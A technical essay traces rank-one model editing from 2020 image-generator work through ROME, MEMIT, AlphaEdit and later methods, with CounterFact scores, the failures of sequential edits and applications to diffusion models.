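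## From the convolutional update to editing a fact in GPT

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes a fact in a GPT model with the update W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, which Bau and colleagues derived for image generators. On their project page, Meng and colleagues write that they "adopt the rank-one memory editing framework" of the 2020 work. The formula is the same, but ROME needs a different way to find the key and value. With a generator, a person can select a horse's head in an image to get the key and copy a hat to get the value, which isn't possible with a sentence.

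### The second matrix of a feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer in a GPT model applies two matrices to each token's state h, with a nonlinear function σ between them:

m = W_out σ(W_in h)

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, h holds 1,600 numbers. The first matrix turns them into 6,400, one for each neuron. The second turns the neurons' activations back into 1,600 numbers, which the model adds to the token's state. Meng and colleagues edit only the second matrix, treating the 6,400 activations, σ(W_in h), as the key and the output m as the value.

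This choice removes the search for Λ that the image researchers needed, because GPT's nonlinear function comes before the edited matrix and helps produce the key. Only a constant bias follows the matrix, and it cancels because Λ depends on the difference between the target output and the current one. The closed-form solution for Λ therefore gives the target output exactly.

Copying a value, as in a generator, also works up to a point in a language model. The first version of the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), took one hidden state from a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe and put it into a sentence about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. GPT-2 XL then predicted that O'Neal plays soccer. But a copied state probably also carries other things the model associates with Rapinoe. ROME instead uses gradient descent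 to find a value that changes one property of the subject.

| | Image generator (2020) | GPT-2 XL (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited weights | one convolution, read as a 2,304 × 512 matrix | second matrix of one feed-forward layer, 1,600 × 6,400 |
| Key | feature vector at one image location | neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name |
| What the key stands for | a kind of place, such as a horse's head | one named thing, such as the Space Needle |
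| Allowing for variation | user marks several similar places | software puts random text before the name |
| New value | copied from another generated picture | found by gradient descent |
| Λ | found by gradient descent | closed formula |
| Source of C | pictures that the network generated | 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text |
| Time per edit | about 8 seconds | about 2 seconds |

The most important change is in what the key stands for. In the 2020 edits, the key for a tower top matched towers in all kinds of pictures, so the edits changed rules about a class of things. In GPT, the key for "Space Needle" should match only that name, so the edit changes one fact.

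The longer key also reduces an edit's effect on other outputs. Editing a key of average rarity changes a typical output by about 1.3% of the requested change, compared with about 4% for a key of 512 numbers.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Suppose a researcher wants GPT-2 XL to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The researcher makes the edit at "le", the last token of the name, in a middle layer chosen based on causal tracing results.

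The software computes the key first. A GPT model processes text from left to right, so the activations at "le" depend only on the name and the text before it. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" therefore give the same key, which identifies the tower but not the fact being asked for.

To even out the influence of earlier text, the software lets the model write short random texts xⱼ, puts each one in front of the name, and averages the activations at "le":

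k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + "Space Needle")

The first version of the method used 50 texts of two to ten tokens. The final version used 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Leaving the texts out lowered Meng and colleagues' overall score, which combines the three measures described below, from 89.2 to 86.1. Using 60 texts instead of 20 also gave 89.2, so a small sample is enough.

Next comes the value. The software replaces the layer's output at "le" with a trial vector z, lets the later layers finish, and adjusts z to reduce a loss with two terms:

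L(z) = −log P_z(Paris | prompt) + λ · D(P_z ‖ P)

P_z stands for the model's probabilities with z in place, and P for its original ones. The weights stay fixed throughout this search.

The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more likely, from 4.6 at a probability of 1% to 0.05 at 95%. The second term uses a different prompt, "Space Needle is a", and penalises z if the model no longer continues it as before, with a word such as "tower". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. It is multiplied by λ, which is 100. The search ends when the loss reaches 0.05, or after 20 to 25 steps. Since D is never negative, reaching 0.05 requires a probability of at least 95% for "Paris" and a D of no more than 0.0005.

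ROME needs the second term because the key is the same for every question about the tower. The layer's other contributions about the Space Needle also depend on that key, so the new value has to preserve them. The loss measures this only for the words that follow "is a", so an edit could disturb the model's predictions about the tower's height or architect without any penalty.

Meng and colleagues call such damage essence drift. When they edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model once described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The larger GPT-J still described it as a game after the same edit.

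Finally, the software computes Λ from the closed formula and adds Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ to the weights. This update is the product of one vector of 1,600 numbers and another of 6,400, but it changes all 10.2 million weights of the matrix. C is computed from 100,000 tokens in random Wikipedia articles, about 16 times the minimum needed to invert it, and these include all kinds of tokens, not only names.

After the edit, the layer returns something close to v* whenever the model processes "Space Needle", and attention in later layers can carry that information to the end of the sentence. The edit can also affect prompts quite different from the one used to make it. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then asked how to get there from Berlin. The output described a train journey to Rome. When they asked what stands across from the tower, the output named the Vatican. These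 examples are hand-picked, so they also built a benchmark.

### CounterFact

CounterFact contains 21,919 records, each specifying one false fact to edit into a model. False facts make a clearer test than corrections because an unedited model usually gives them a low probability, so a high probability afterwards must come from the edit. The researchers drew each false answer from the answers that other subjects have for the same relation, so it is always of the right type. For example, one record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

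Each record includes two rewordings of the statement, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". It also includes up to ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects with the same true answer. For Gazi University, these include the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society, both in Ankara. The researchers found these neighbours by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts. They expected related subjects to have similar keys, which would make the model's answers about them the most likely to change by mistake.

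Three scores follow from these prompts:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one, given the original wording.
- **Paraphrase score** is the same share for the rewordings.
- **Neighbourhood score** is the share of neighbour prompts on which the model still finds the old, correct answer more probable than the new one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

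The scores compare only two answers. An edit that gives "Glasgow" 2% and "Ankara" 1% counts as a success, even if the model would write something else. The paper therefore also reports the average difference between the two probabilities.

CounterFact's choice of neighbours makes it much more sensitive to side effects. An older question-answering test called zsRE checks an edit against a randomly chosen, unrelated question. On GPT-2 Large, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning lowered the specificity score from 22.5% to 22.4% on zsRE, but from 75.7% to 61.5% on CounterFact's neighbours.

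### ROME against other editors

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with five other methods. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the second matrix of one feed-forward layer on the new statement. A constrained version, from Zhu and colleagues (2020), also kept each weight within a small fixed distance of its old value. Knowledge Neurons, by Dai and colleagues, finds about ten neurons that matter most for a fact and adds a multiple of the new answer's word vector to their outputs. The other two, KE (Knowledge Editor, by De Cao, Aziz and Titov) and MEND, are separate networks trained in advance to turn the gradient for a new statement into a weight change. Meng and colleagues tested both as originally trained and after training on part of CounterFact.

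The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. The last row gives ROME's scores in the final version of the paper, and all other rows come from the first version.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
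| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 |
| MEND | 94.3 | 57.7 | 45.0 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 62.7 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| ROME, layer 15 | 99.9 | 88.6 | 74.1 |
| ROME, layer 18 (final) | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The unedited model prefers the correct answer on 78.1% of neighbour prompts, so no editor could be expected to do much better than that. After ROME's edits, the figure was 2.7 points lower. Plain fine-tuning learned the new fact just as reliably, but afterwards the model preferred the new answer for about 60% of the neighbours. For example, moving Gazi University to Glasgow would often have moved other Turkish institutions there too. Constrained fine-tuning protected the neighbours better but failed on half of the rewordings.

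The contrast was larger on GPT-J. In the first version of the paper, the neighbourhood score was 10.3% after fine-tuning and 79.4% after ROME, compared with 83.0% for the unedited model.

ROME looks weaker when measured by the average difference in probability between the new answer and the old one. With the first version of the method, the new answer's probability was 94 percentage points higher on the original wording but only 33 points higher on rewordings. The final version did better, at least on two smaller GPT-2 models, where the difference on rewordings was 57 and 60 points.

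As in the image experiments, the fine-tuning baselines had no term to preserve the network's ordinary behaviour, while ROME has both C and the second loss term. An earlier experiment suggests that adding such a term would help only partly. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MEND, tested fine-tuning on the new statement while continuing to train on the original data. This protected unrelated answers better, but the edit still carried over poorly to rewordings. The method also requires the original training data, which few users of a model have.

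Meng and colleagues also asked fifteen volunteers to rank passages that GPT-2 XL wrote about 50 false facts after ROME, after constrained fine-tuning and without any edit. The volunteers found ROME's passages much more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent. The automatic measure of fluency, which only detects repetitive text, had not shown this difference.

Some generated passages contain errors that the evaluation scores don't reflect. After an edit to make GPT-J describe Garth Knox as a native of Frankfurt, the model wrote that his parents came from Frankfurt but that he was born and raised in Hanover. After an edit to make GPT-2 XL describe the ice hockey player Marián Hossa as a baseball player, the model called him a pitcher without a good fastball and the first African-American in the big leagues. Meng and colleagues warned that an edited model invents plausible details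 like these, and that people should not rely on large language models as an authority on facts.

### Layers, tokens and the attention test

The two ROME rows in the table fit the earlier finding that edits generalize best at layer 18 of the subject's last token. The paraphrase score rose by almost eight points when the edit moved from layer 15 to layer 18. Other details of the method also changed between the versions, so the layer may not account for all of the gain.

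The best layer to edit depends on the editing method. When the researchers tuned the settings for plain fine-tuning in the same way, it worked best at layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 of 28 in GPT-J. These results would contradict ROME's if success at a layer showed where a model stores its facts.

To test whether the location of an edit matters, Meng and colleagues also edited the late site that tracing had found, where attention copies information to the end of the prompt. They fine-tuned the attention weights of layer 33 on 350 false facts and limited how far each weight could move. The model usually learned to complete the original sentence with the new answer, and its answers about neighbouring subjects hardly changed. But it almost never gave the new answer when the prompt was reworded. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model completed the training sentence with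 "Rome" but called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it was. The researchers concluded that the middle feed-forward layers store a model's knowledge, while late attention governs which words it produces.

The two edits differ in method as well as location. ROME writes an optimised value along a chosen direction, whereas the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning. Constrained fine-tuning of feed-forward weights also did badly on rewordings (48.7%), so the constraint, rather than attention, may explain part of the failure. A rank-one edit of an attention matrix would have been a closer comparison.

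### One fact, in one direction

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a way to study how models store facts, not as a practical tool for updating them. ROME edits one fact at a time, while their later method, MEMIT, edits thousands at once.

An edit also works in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should say the tower is there when a prompt names it. A prompt such as "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the" doesn't contain the name, so the key for "Space Needle" never arises, the edit has almost no effect, and the model can still answer "Space Needle". Changing both statements takes two edits, one with a key for the tower and one with a key for the city.

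The same reasoning applies to the image edits, though people are unlikely to see it as a limit there. Putting hats on horses' heads changes what the generator draws for the key "horse's head", but it doesn't make horses appear under hats.

### How direct the line from images is

The formula is one reason to think the GPT update descends directly from the convolutional one. In their appendix, Meng and colleagues describe the derivation as a review of classical constrained least squares and the rank-one rule that Bau and colleagues proposed. Both papers cite Kohonen and Anderson for the memory model.

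Bau was the first author of the 2020 paper, and the ROME paper lists Meng and Bau as equal contributors. In his thesis, finished in August 2021, Bau thanks all three of his later ROME co-authors, Meng, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov. Both papers acknowledge the same two grants from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The 2020 paper's closing mention of GPT-3 shows that the move to language was already being considered.

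The idea in ROME that feed-forward layers store knowledge has a different origin. It came from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from memory networks, which compare an input with a list of stored keys and return a weighted sum of the matching values. A feed-forward layer computes almost the same thing. Each row of the first matrix acts as a key, the activation of its neuron measures how well the input matches that key, and the neuron's weights in the second matrix are the value.

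Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Fragments for neurons in the lower layers often ended in the same word, while those for neurons in the upper layers tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

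The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether its top word was the one that followed the text fragment that activated the neuron most strongly. In the first ten layers this almost never happened. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any individual neuron.

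ROME took from this work the place to edit but not the definition of a memory. Geva and colleagues' keys are fixed weights, one per neuron. Meng and colleagues' key is the whole pattern of activations, which changes with the input. The two descriptions fit the same arithmetic, and they can be translated into each other. If wᵢ is the value of neuron i, a column of the second matrix, ROME changes it to

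wᵢ + dᵢΛ

where dᵢ is entry i of the update direction. Every neuron's value moves along the same vector Λ, some far and some hardly at all. In the worked example with two inputs, the two values moved by 0.2 and 0.8.

Knowledge Neurons follows the per-neuron view and edits only a handful of values. Its efficacy of 28.7%, against 22.2% for the unedited model, suggests that a fact in GPT-2 XL isn't controlled by just a few neurons. This is consistent with Geva and colleagues' finding that layers combine many neurons, and with the watermark experiment, where one direction did better than 30 units. The test may understate how well the method works, though, because it was designed for BERT, a different type of language model, and Meng and colleagues used its default settings. Researchers still use the per-neuron view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*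 (2025) compares the neurons of feed-forward layers with the features that sparse autoencoders extract.

MEND had reached rank-one edits of language models by another route. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is already a rank-one matrix:

gradient = δuᵀ

Here u is the input to the matrix, which ROME calls the key, and δ measures how the loss changes with each output. A plain gradient step therefore moves the weights along the key, as in the simpler method of the worked example. ROME replaces u with C⁻¹u. Mitchell and colleagues train a small network that turns u and δ into a new pair of vectors, whose product becomes the edit. Each training step includes an edit, a reworded version of it and an unrelated input. The network learns to make the edited model answer the rewording correctly without changing its predictions on the unrelated input.

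The MEND paper justifies the rank-one form by the earlier success of low-rank changes in fine-tuning, not by a theory of memory. MEND's training uses random inputs as its unrelated examples, which may explain why it did poorly on CounterFact's closely related neighbours. Once trained, MEND makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, but the training takes hours or days, while ROME needs no training.

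*Fast Model Editing at Scale* appeared in October 2021, four months before the first version of ROME. It defined a good edit much as ROME later did, as one that works on the given input, carries over to rewordings and doesn't change the output for unrelated inputs. Mitchell and colleagues credit earlier work for this formulation. So before ROME, researchers on language models already had the task, several methods and the zsRE test. The 2020 work on images supplied the direction C⁻¹k* and the constrained problem behind it, which let ROME edit a fact without first training an editor.

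The 2021 classifier experiments may not have been a step from the 2020 paper to ROME, although they came between the two. The ROME paper doesn't cite Santurkar and colleagues, even though Bau co-wrote both papers. The project page lists related work on model editing in computer vision, including *Sketch Your Own GAN*, the 2020 paper and a method that adapts generators from text descriptions, but not the classifier paper.

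Nothing in the methods suggests that ROME drew on the classifier paper, either. The classifier edit finds its values by running an unaltered copy of the picture through the network. ROME has no such copy and finds its value by optimisation, a step with no counterpart in the classifier work. The classifier paper is therefore better described as a second application of the 2020 update, one that ROME did not need. Citations can't settle what Bau learned from working on both. His thesis thanks Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras in the same paragraph as Meng, and the classifier results may at least have encouraged the group to think the update would work outside image generators.

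## What the update leaves unprotected when edits accumulate

The church generator in Bau's slides still drew churches after three successive edits, but people who edit language models want to change thousands of facts. The constrained update is exact for the newest pair but protects the old ones only on average, so it guarantees nothing about earlier edits or the combined effect of many small changes.

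### How stacked edits interfere

In the worked example, the first edit moved the weights from (1, 3) to (1.2, 3.8), so that the key (1, 1) returned 5. Suppose a user now wants the key (2, 1), which returns 6.2, to return 5.2. C still describes only the two original keys, so d is (0.5, 1) and the weights become (0.95, 3.3). The key (2, 1) now returns exactly 5.2, but (1, 1) returns 4.25, so the second edit has undone three quarters of the increase from the first.

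The side effects on ordinary outputs also add up. For two edits, the total disturbance is the sum of the separate disturbances plus

2 (Λ₁ᵀΛ₂)(k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂)

If the edits are unrelated, terms like this one tend to cancel and the squared changes add. One edit to a key of average rarity produces a squared change in ordinary outputs that is 1/N of the squared change requested, so n such edits produce about n/N of it. In GPT-2 XL, where N is 6,400, 1,600 edits would move a typical output about half as far as each edit moves its own target. This estimate assumes that all edits are the same size, but in practice they grow.

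### MEMIT: many facts in one calculation

A group that again included Bau dropped the exact constraint. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which fits old and new pairs together by least squares:

minimize Σ_old ‖ΔW k‖² + Σ_new ‖(W₀ + ΔW)k − v‖²

Put the new keys side by side as the columns of K₁ and their new values as the columns of V₁, and let R = V₁ − W₀K₁ be the gaps to close. Subtracting the normal equation for the old pairs, as in the derivation for one edit, gives

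ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys. The factor λ, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old pairs get relative to the new ones. The matrix now includes the new keys too, so the update accounts for how facts in the same batch could overwrite one another.

For a single fact, the formula reduces to

ΔW = (v* − W₀k*)(C₀⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (1 + k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*)

This is ROME's update with a 1 added to the denominator. The direction is the same, but the output moves by only s/(1 + s) of the requested change, where s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. With C₀ = C in the worked example, s is 1.25, so the output rises by 0.56 instead of 1. In GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 numbers, the output for a key of average rarity would move by about 52% of the requested change at λ = 15,000.

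MEMIT makes up for the shortfall by spreading each edit over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Gradient descent first finds the hidden state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. MEMIT then edits the layers in order. The first edit closes a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and this target, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys before each edit because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

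The main test inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J. The table gives percentages, with the same three scores as for ROME.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, all at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

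The scores in ROME's row are those of a broken model, since a model that has lost all its knowledge gets about 50% on each of these two-way comparisons. ROME worked well for ten facts and got worse from 32 onward. Fine-tuning scored well on efficacy, but the model could no longer write sensible text. MEND hardly changed the model at all. MEMIT also worked on the larger GPT-NeoX, with an efficacy of 97.2% and a neighbourhood score of 70.8%, down from 81.6% before editing.

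The comparison with ROME isn't quite fair, because MEMIT made one large edit and ROME made 10,000 small ones.

### How much the exact constraint matters

Gupta and colleagues treated ROME and MEMIT as two solutions to the same problem, preserving old outputs while storing new ones. They used each method to edit a single layer, one fact at a time, starting from the unedited model for each of 1,000 facts. The overall scores were 89.6 and 89.5 on GPT-2 XL, 92.3 for both on GPT-J, and 91.7 and 90.9 on Llama-2-7B. The similarity is unsurprising, since for one fact the two formulas differ only by the 1 in MEMIT's denominator.

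"A Unified Framework for Model Editing" also tests MEMIT without its spreading step. Editing a single layer, MEMIT could store a batch of 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama-2-7B and 4,096 in GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, spreading the edit helped on the two GPT models but not on Llama. The paper's own method, EMMET, uses the exact update for several keys from the earlier derivation, slightly relaxed for stability. It performed much like MEMIT on batches of up to 10,000 facts. So MEMIT's advantage over ROME seems to come mostly from solving for many facts together and using more layers.

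MEMIT loses much of this advantage when it edits facts one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT and ROME this way on GPT-J. ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT, but MEMIT's neighbourhood score still fell continuously.

### The fault in ROME's code

Some ROME edits broke a model immediately. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, studied these "disabling edits", after which a model may repeat a single word, forget earlier edits and fail to learn new ones. They measured the size of the weight change in 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J and found a cluster of unusually large ones. Nothing in the derivation explained these, so they read the code. It computed

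ΔW = (v* − W₀k°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°)

where k̄ is the averaged key and k° the key without a prefix, the mismatch that Yang and colleagues also found. The formula still returns v* exactly for k°, which is why a test of the edited fact alone wouldn't catch the fault. But k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is always positive for a real key, while the mixed product can come arbitrarily close to zero.

The repaired version, r-ROME, uses k̄ throughout. The table shows what the repair achieved on the same 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J.

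| Version | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | separate | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| r-ROME | separate | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| Original code | stacked | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | stacked | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |

The fault explains most of the collapse in efficacy, and probably much of why ROME did poorly against MEMIT in a comparison made before the repair. It doesn't explain the damage to neighbours. With r-ROME, stacking the edits instead of making them separately still lowered the neighbour score by 21 points. Gupta and colleagues also found that performance on general language tasks declined and the weight changes grew as edits accumulated, which they describe as an inherent limitation of ROME.

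The repair also works less well when the subject comes at the start of a prompt. Yang and colleagues found that using the averaged key consistently prevented collapse in these cases but often failed to insert the fact, because a prompt that begins with the subject's name produces a different key. Putting random text in front of the test prompts brought efficacy back to 100%, but the edits still carried over to only 16.9% of rewordings in GPT-2 XL and 32.9% in GPT-J.

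### Weights that grow with every edit

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give a reason for the growing changes. They simplify the update by setting C to the identity matrix. An edit then replaces the layer's output for one key and leaves its output for perpendicular keys alone, so the squared size of the weights changes by

‖Wₙ‖² − ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k*‖²

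In the worked example, the move along the key from (1, 3) to (1.5, 3.5) raises the squared size from 10 to 14.5, an increase of (25 − 16)/2 = 4.5. The weights grow whenever new values are longer than the ones they replace. Gradient descent finds each new value inside the already edited model, and it finds longer values when the weights are larger. Growth in the weights therefore leads to more growth, and measurements on Llama-3 and GPT-J fit an exponential curve.

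On Llama-3-8B, with one fact per edit, MEMIT collapsed after about 400 edits. Rescaling every new value to the typical length of new values in the unedited model postponed the collapse to about 1,500 edits. It also let AlphaEdit, which otherwise collapsed at about 4,000 edits, get through all of CounterFact, nearly 21,000 edits. With rescaling, the model ended with an efficacy of 98.0%, but its neighbourhood score had fallen from 89.8% before any edits to 60.4%.

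Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, had also identified growing weights as a cause, along with overfitting to the edited facts. They stopped the search for each value early and limited weight growth, which let them make 10,000 edits in sequence without lowering performance on other tasks.

### Damage to the relations between facts

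C measures how much the outputs change, but not whether they remain consistent with one another. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) built a small world in which they could see the difference. It has 2,048 entities arranged in three circles, each in a different random order. Relations link an entity to its neighbours up to four steps away in either direction, which gives eight relations per circle and 24 in all. They trained a two-layer model on random walks through these links, and the model's internal representations formed rings that matched the circles.

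Facts in this world depend on one another. If entity 5 is one step clockwise from entity 4, then 4 must be one step anticlockwise from 5, and the two-step relations must agree as well. When the researchers used ROME to change one link, the edit distorted the representations of many other entities, sometimes so much that the ring disappeared, and the model got worse at recalling facts and inferring new ones. The damage grew with the distance on the circle between the old answer and the new one.

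A false link contradicts all the links around it, so some inconsistency is unavoidable. The ring's collapse is a stronger effect because it reaches entities that the edit didn't mention. The damage may be worse in this model, with its two layers and 2,048 closely related entities, than in a large one, but similar distortions also appeared in Llama and Mamba models, for example among the days of the week.

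### AlphaEdit: using only the spare directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, stopped trading old pairs against new ones. Instead, they restrict the weight change to directions that ordinary keys don't use. The software finds these as the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalues near zero. With these as the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ removes everything else from a vector. The update is

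ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix.

For one fact and no earlier edits, this changes the weights along d = Pk*, where ROME uses d = C⁻¹k*. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the update more along more heavily used directions, while P blocks the heavily used directions completely and treats all the others alike. If P blocks the first direction in the worked example, d becomes (0, 1). Ignoring the small correction from I, the edited weights are (1, 4), which return 5 for (1, 1). The output for the stored key (2, 0) doesn't change, but the output for (0, 1) rises from 3 to 4. The total squared change is 1, compared with 0.8 for the constrained update.

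Fang and colleagues prove that the update leaves preserved outputs unchanged, but the proof needs directions that no preserved key uses. No such directions exist when C has an inverse, as ROME requires. In practice, AlphaEdit treats every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, so the protection is approximate, and small changes to preserved outputs from each edit can matter after thousands of edits.

The K_p term protects earlier edits only by weighing them against the new ones. In the worked example, adding the key (1, 1) to C before the second edit would leave that key's output at 4.33 instead of 4.25. A layer with two inputs has almost no room for a compromise between old and new edits, while a GPT-J layer with 16,384 inputs has much more.

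After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9% and a neighbourhood score of 67.9%, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT was nearly as effective, and AlphaEdit's advantage was mainly in the neighbourhood score (75.5% against 63.6%). General language tests showed no loss after 3,000 edits.

### Ten thousand edits and more

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores and then continued. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact.

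| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

GPT-J's drop at 5,000 edits is more likely a measurement fault than a real loss, and Suresh and Hariharan leave that possibility open. The score at 10,000 edits includes the first 5,000 facts, and a model that had lost those could hardly regain them from edits to other facts. Llama-3's failure looks real because it occurs near the 4,000 edits at which AlphaEdit collapsed in the study of growing weights, and *HoReN* (2026) also reports a sharp fall between 2,000 and 5,000 edits. Llama-3-8B's score on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

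AlphaEdit also failed on two newer designs after only 2,000 edits, with an efficacy of 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma-2, compared with 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B. Gemma-2 rescales a feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the token's state. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this rescaling breaks the method's assumption that a change in the weights passes straight through to that state.

Batch size matters as well as the total number of edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, made 10,000 edits in batches of 1, 20 and 200, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. With batches of one, AlphaEdit scored zero on all three measures on Llama-3. Larger batches helped because they required fewer separate changes to the weights.

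GEDIT blocks the most heavily used directions, as AlphaEdit does, and weights the rest by how much ordinary keys use them, as C⁻¹ does. It also sets the strength of the protection for each edit using a version of k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, the score in the earlier formula for how much an edit disturbs other keys. At a fixed strength, edits with high scores succeeded more often but did more harm to neighbours. The formula predicts less disturbance from editing rare keys, which have high scores, but it assumes that every edit is exact. A least-squares edit applies more of the change to a rare key, and so also to the similar keys of its neighbours.

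GEDIT stayed stable at every batch size but still did damage. GPT-J's top prediction was right for 14.3% of neighbour prompts before the edits and 6.1% after 10,000 single edits. The researchers also found that a larger total disturbance didn't always do more harm to neighbours. A small average change is therefore an imperfect goal, as the ring experiment also suggests.

Other recent methods handle similar numbers of edits in different ways. *BetaEdit* (2026) extends the protected directions to cover past edits, which kept several editing methods working through 10,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and shows examples of successful edits after 20,000.

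The longest editing sequences come from methods that leave the model's original weights unchanged and store new facts in an added memory. After 15,000 edits to Llama-3, *MEMOIR* (2025) answered 87% of edited questions and 78% of reworded ones correctly, compared with 2% of each for AlphaEdit. HoReN stores each fact in its own entry, so adding one doesn't disturb the others, and it kept all its scores above 0.89 after 50,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B. In a shared matrix such as Kohonen's memory, every pair is spread over all the matrix's entries, so adding a pair can disturb the existing ones.

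### The update returns to image generation

The generators of 2020 took no text, but newer ones produce images from a text prompt. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The prompt affects the image through cross-attention layers. In these layers, one matrix turns each word's vector into an attention key, which affects where in the image the word acts, and another turns it into a value, which affects what appears there. In the memory view, however, the key is the word's vector itself, the input to both matrices.

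*Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) presents Perfusion, which teaches a text-to-image model a new concept, such as a particular toy cat. It keeps the rank-one weight change of 2020, so the file for each concept is small. The method ties the new concept's attention key to that of a broader word, such as "toy". This can go too far, so that a toy cat tied to "toy" comes out in a childish style. A gate lets the user set how strongly the concept acts during image generation. The plain update has no such control, because dᵀk/dᵀk* fixes the share of the change that every other key receives.

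*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduces UCE, which edits many concepts at once. It changes the cross-attention matrices to minimize

Σ_edit ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_keep ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

where the cᵢ are the vectors of words to change and the cⱼ those of words to preserve. To erase a painter's style, a user can set v* to the output for a neutral phrase such as "art". The solution has a closed form, and, as *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) points out, computing it requires no images.

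The UCE paper's appendix shows that UCE's calculation becomes MEMIT's if the list of preserved words covers most of what the model knows. The list replaces C₀, so a person chooses what to protect instead of relying on a random sample. If the list is too short, the matrix has no inverse, so UCE adds many more words.

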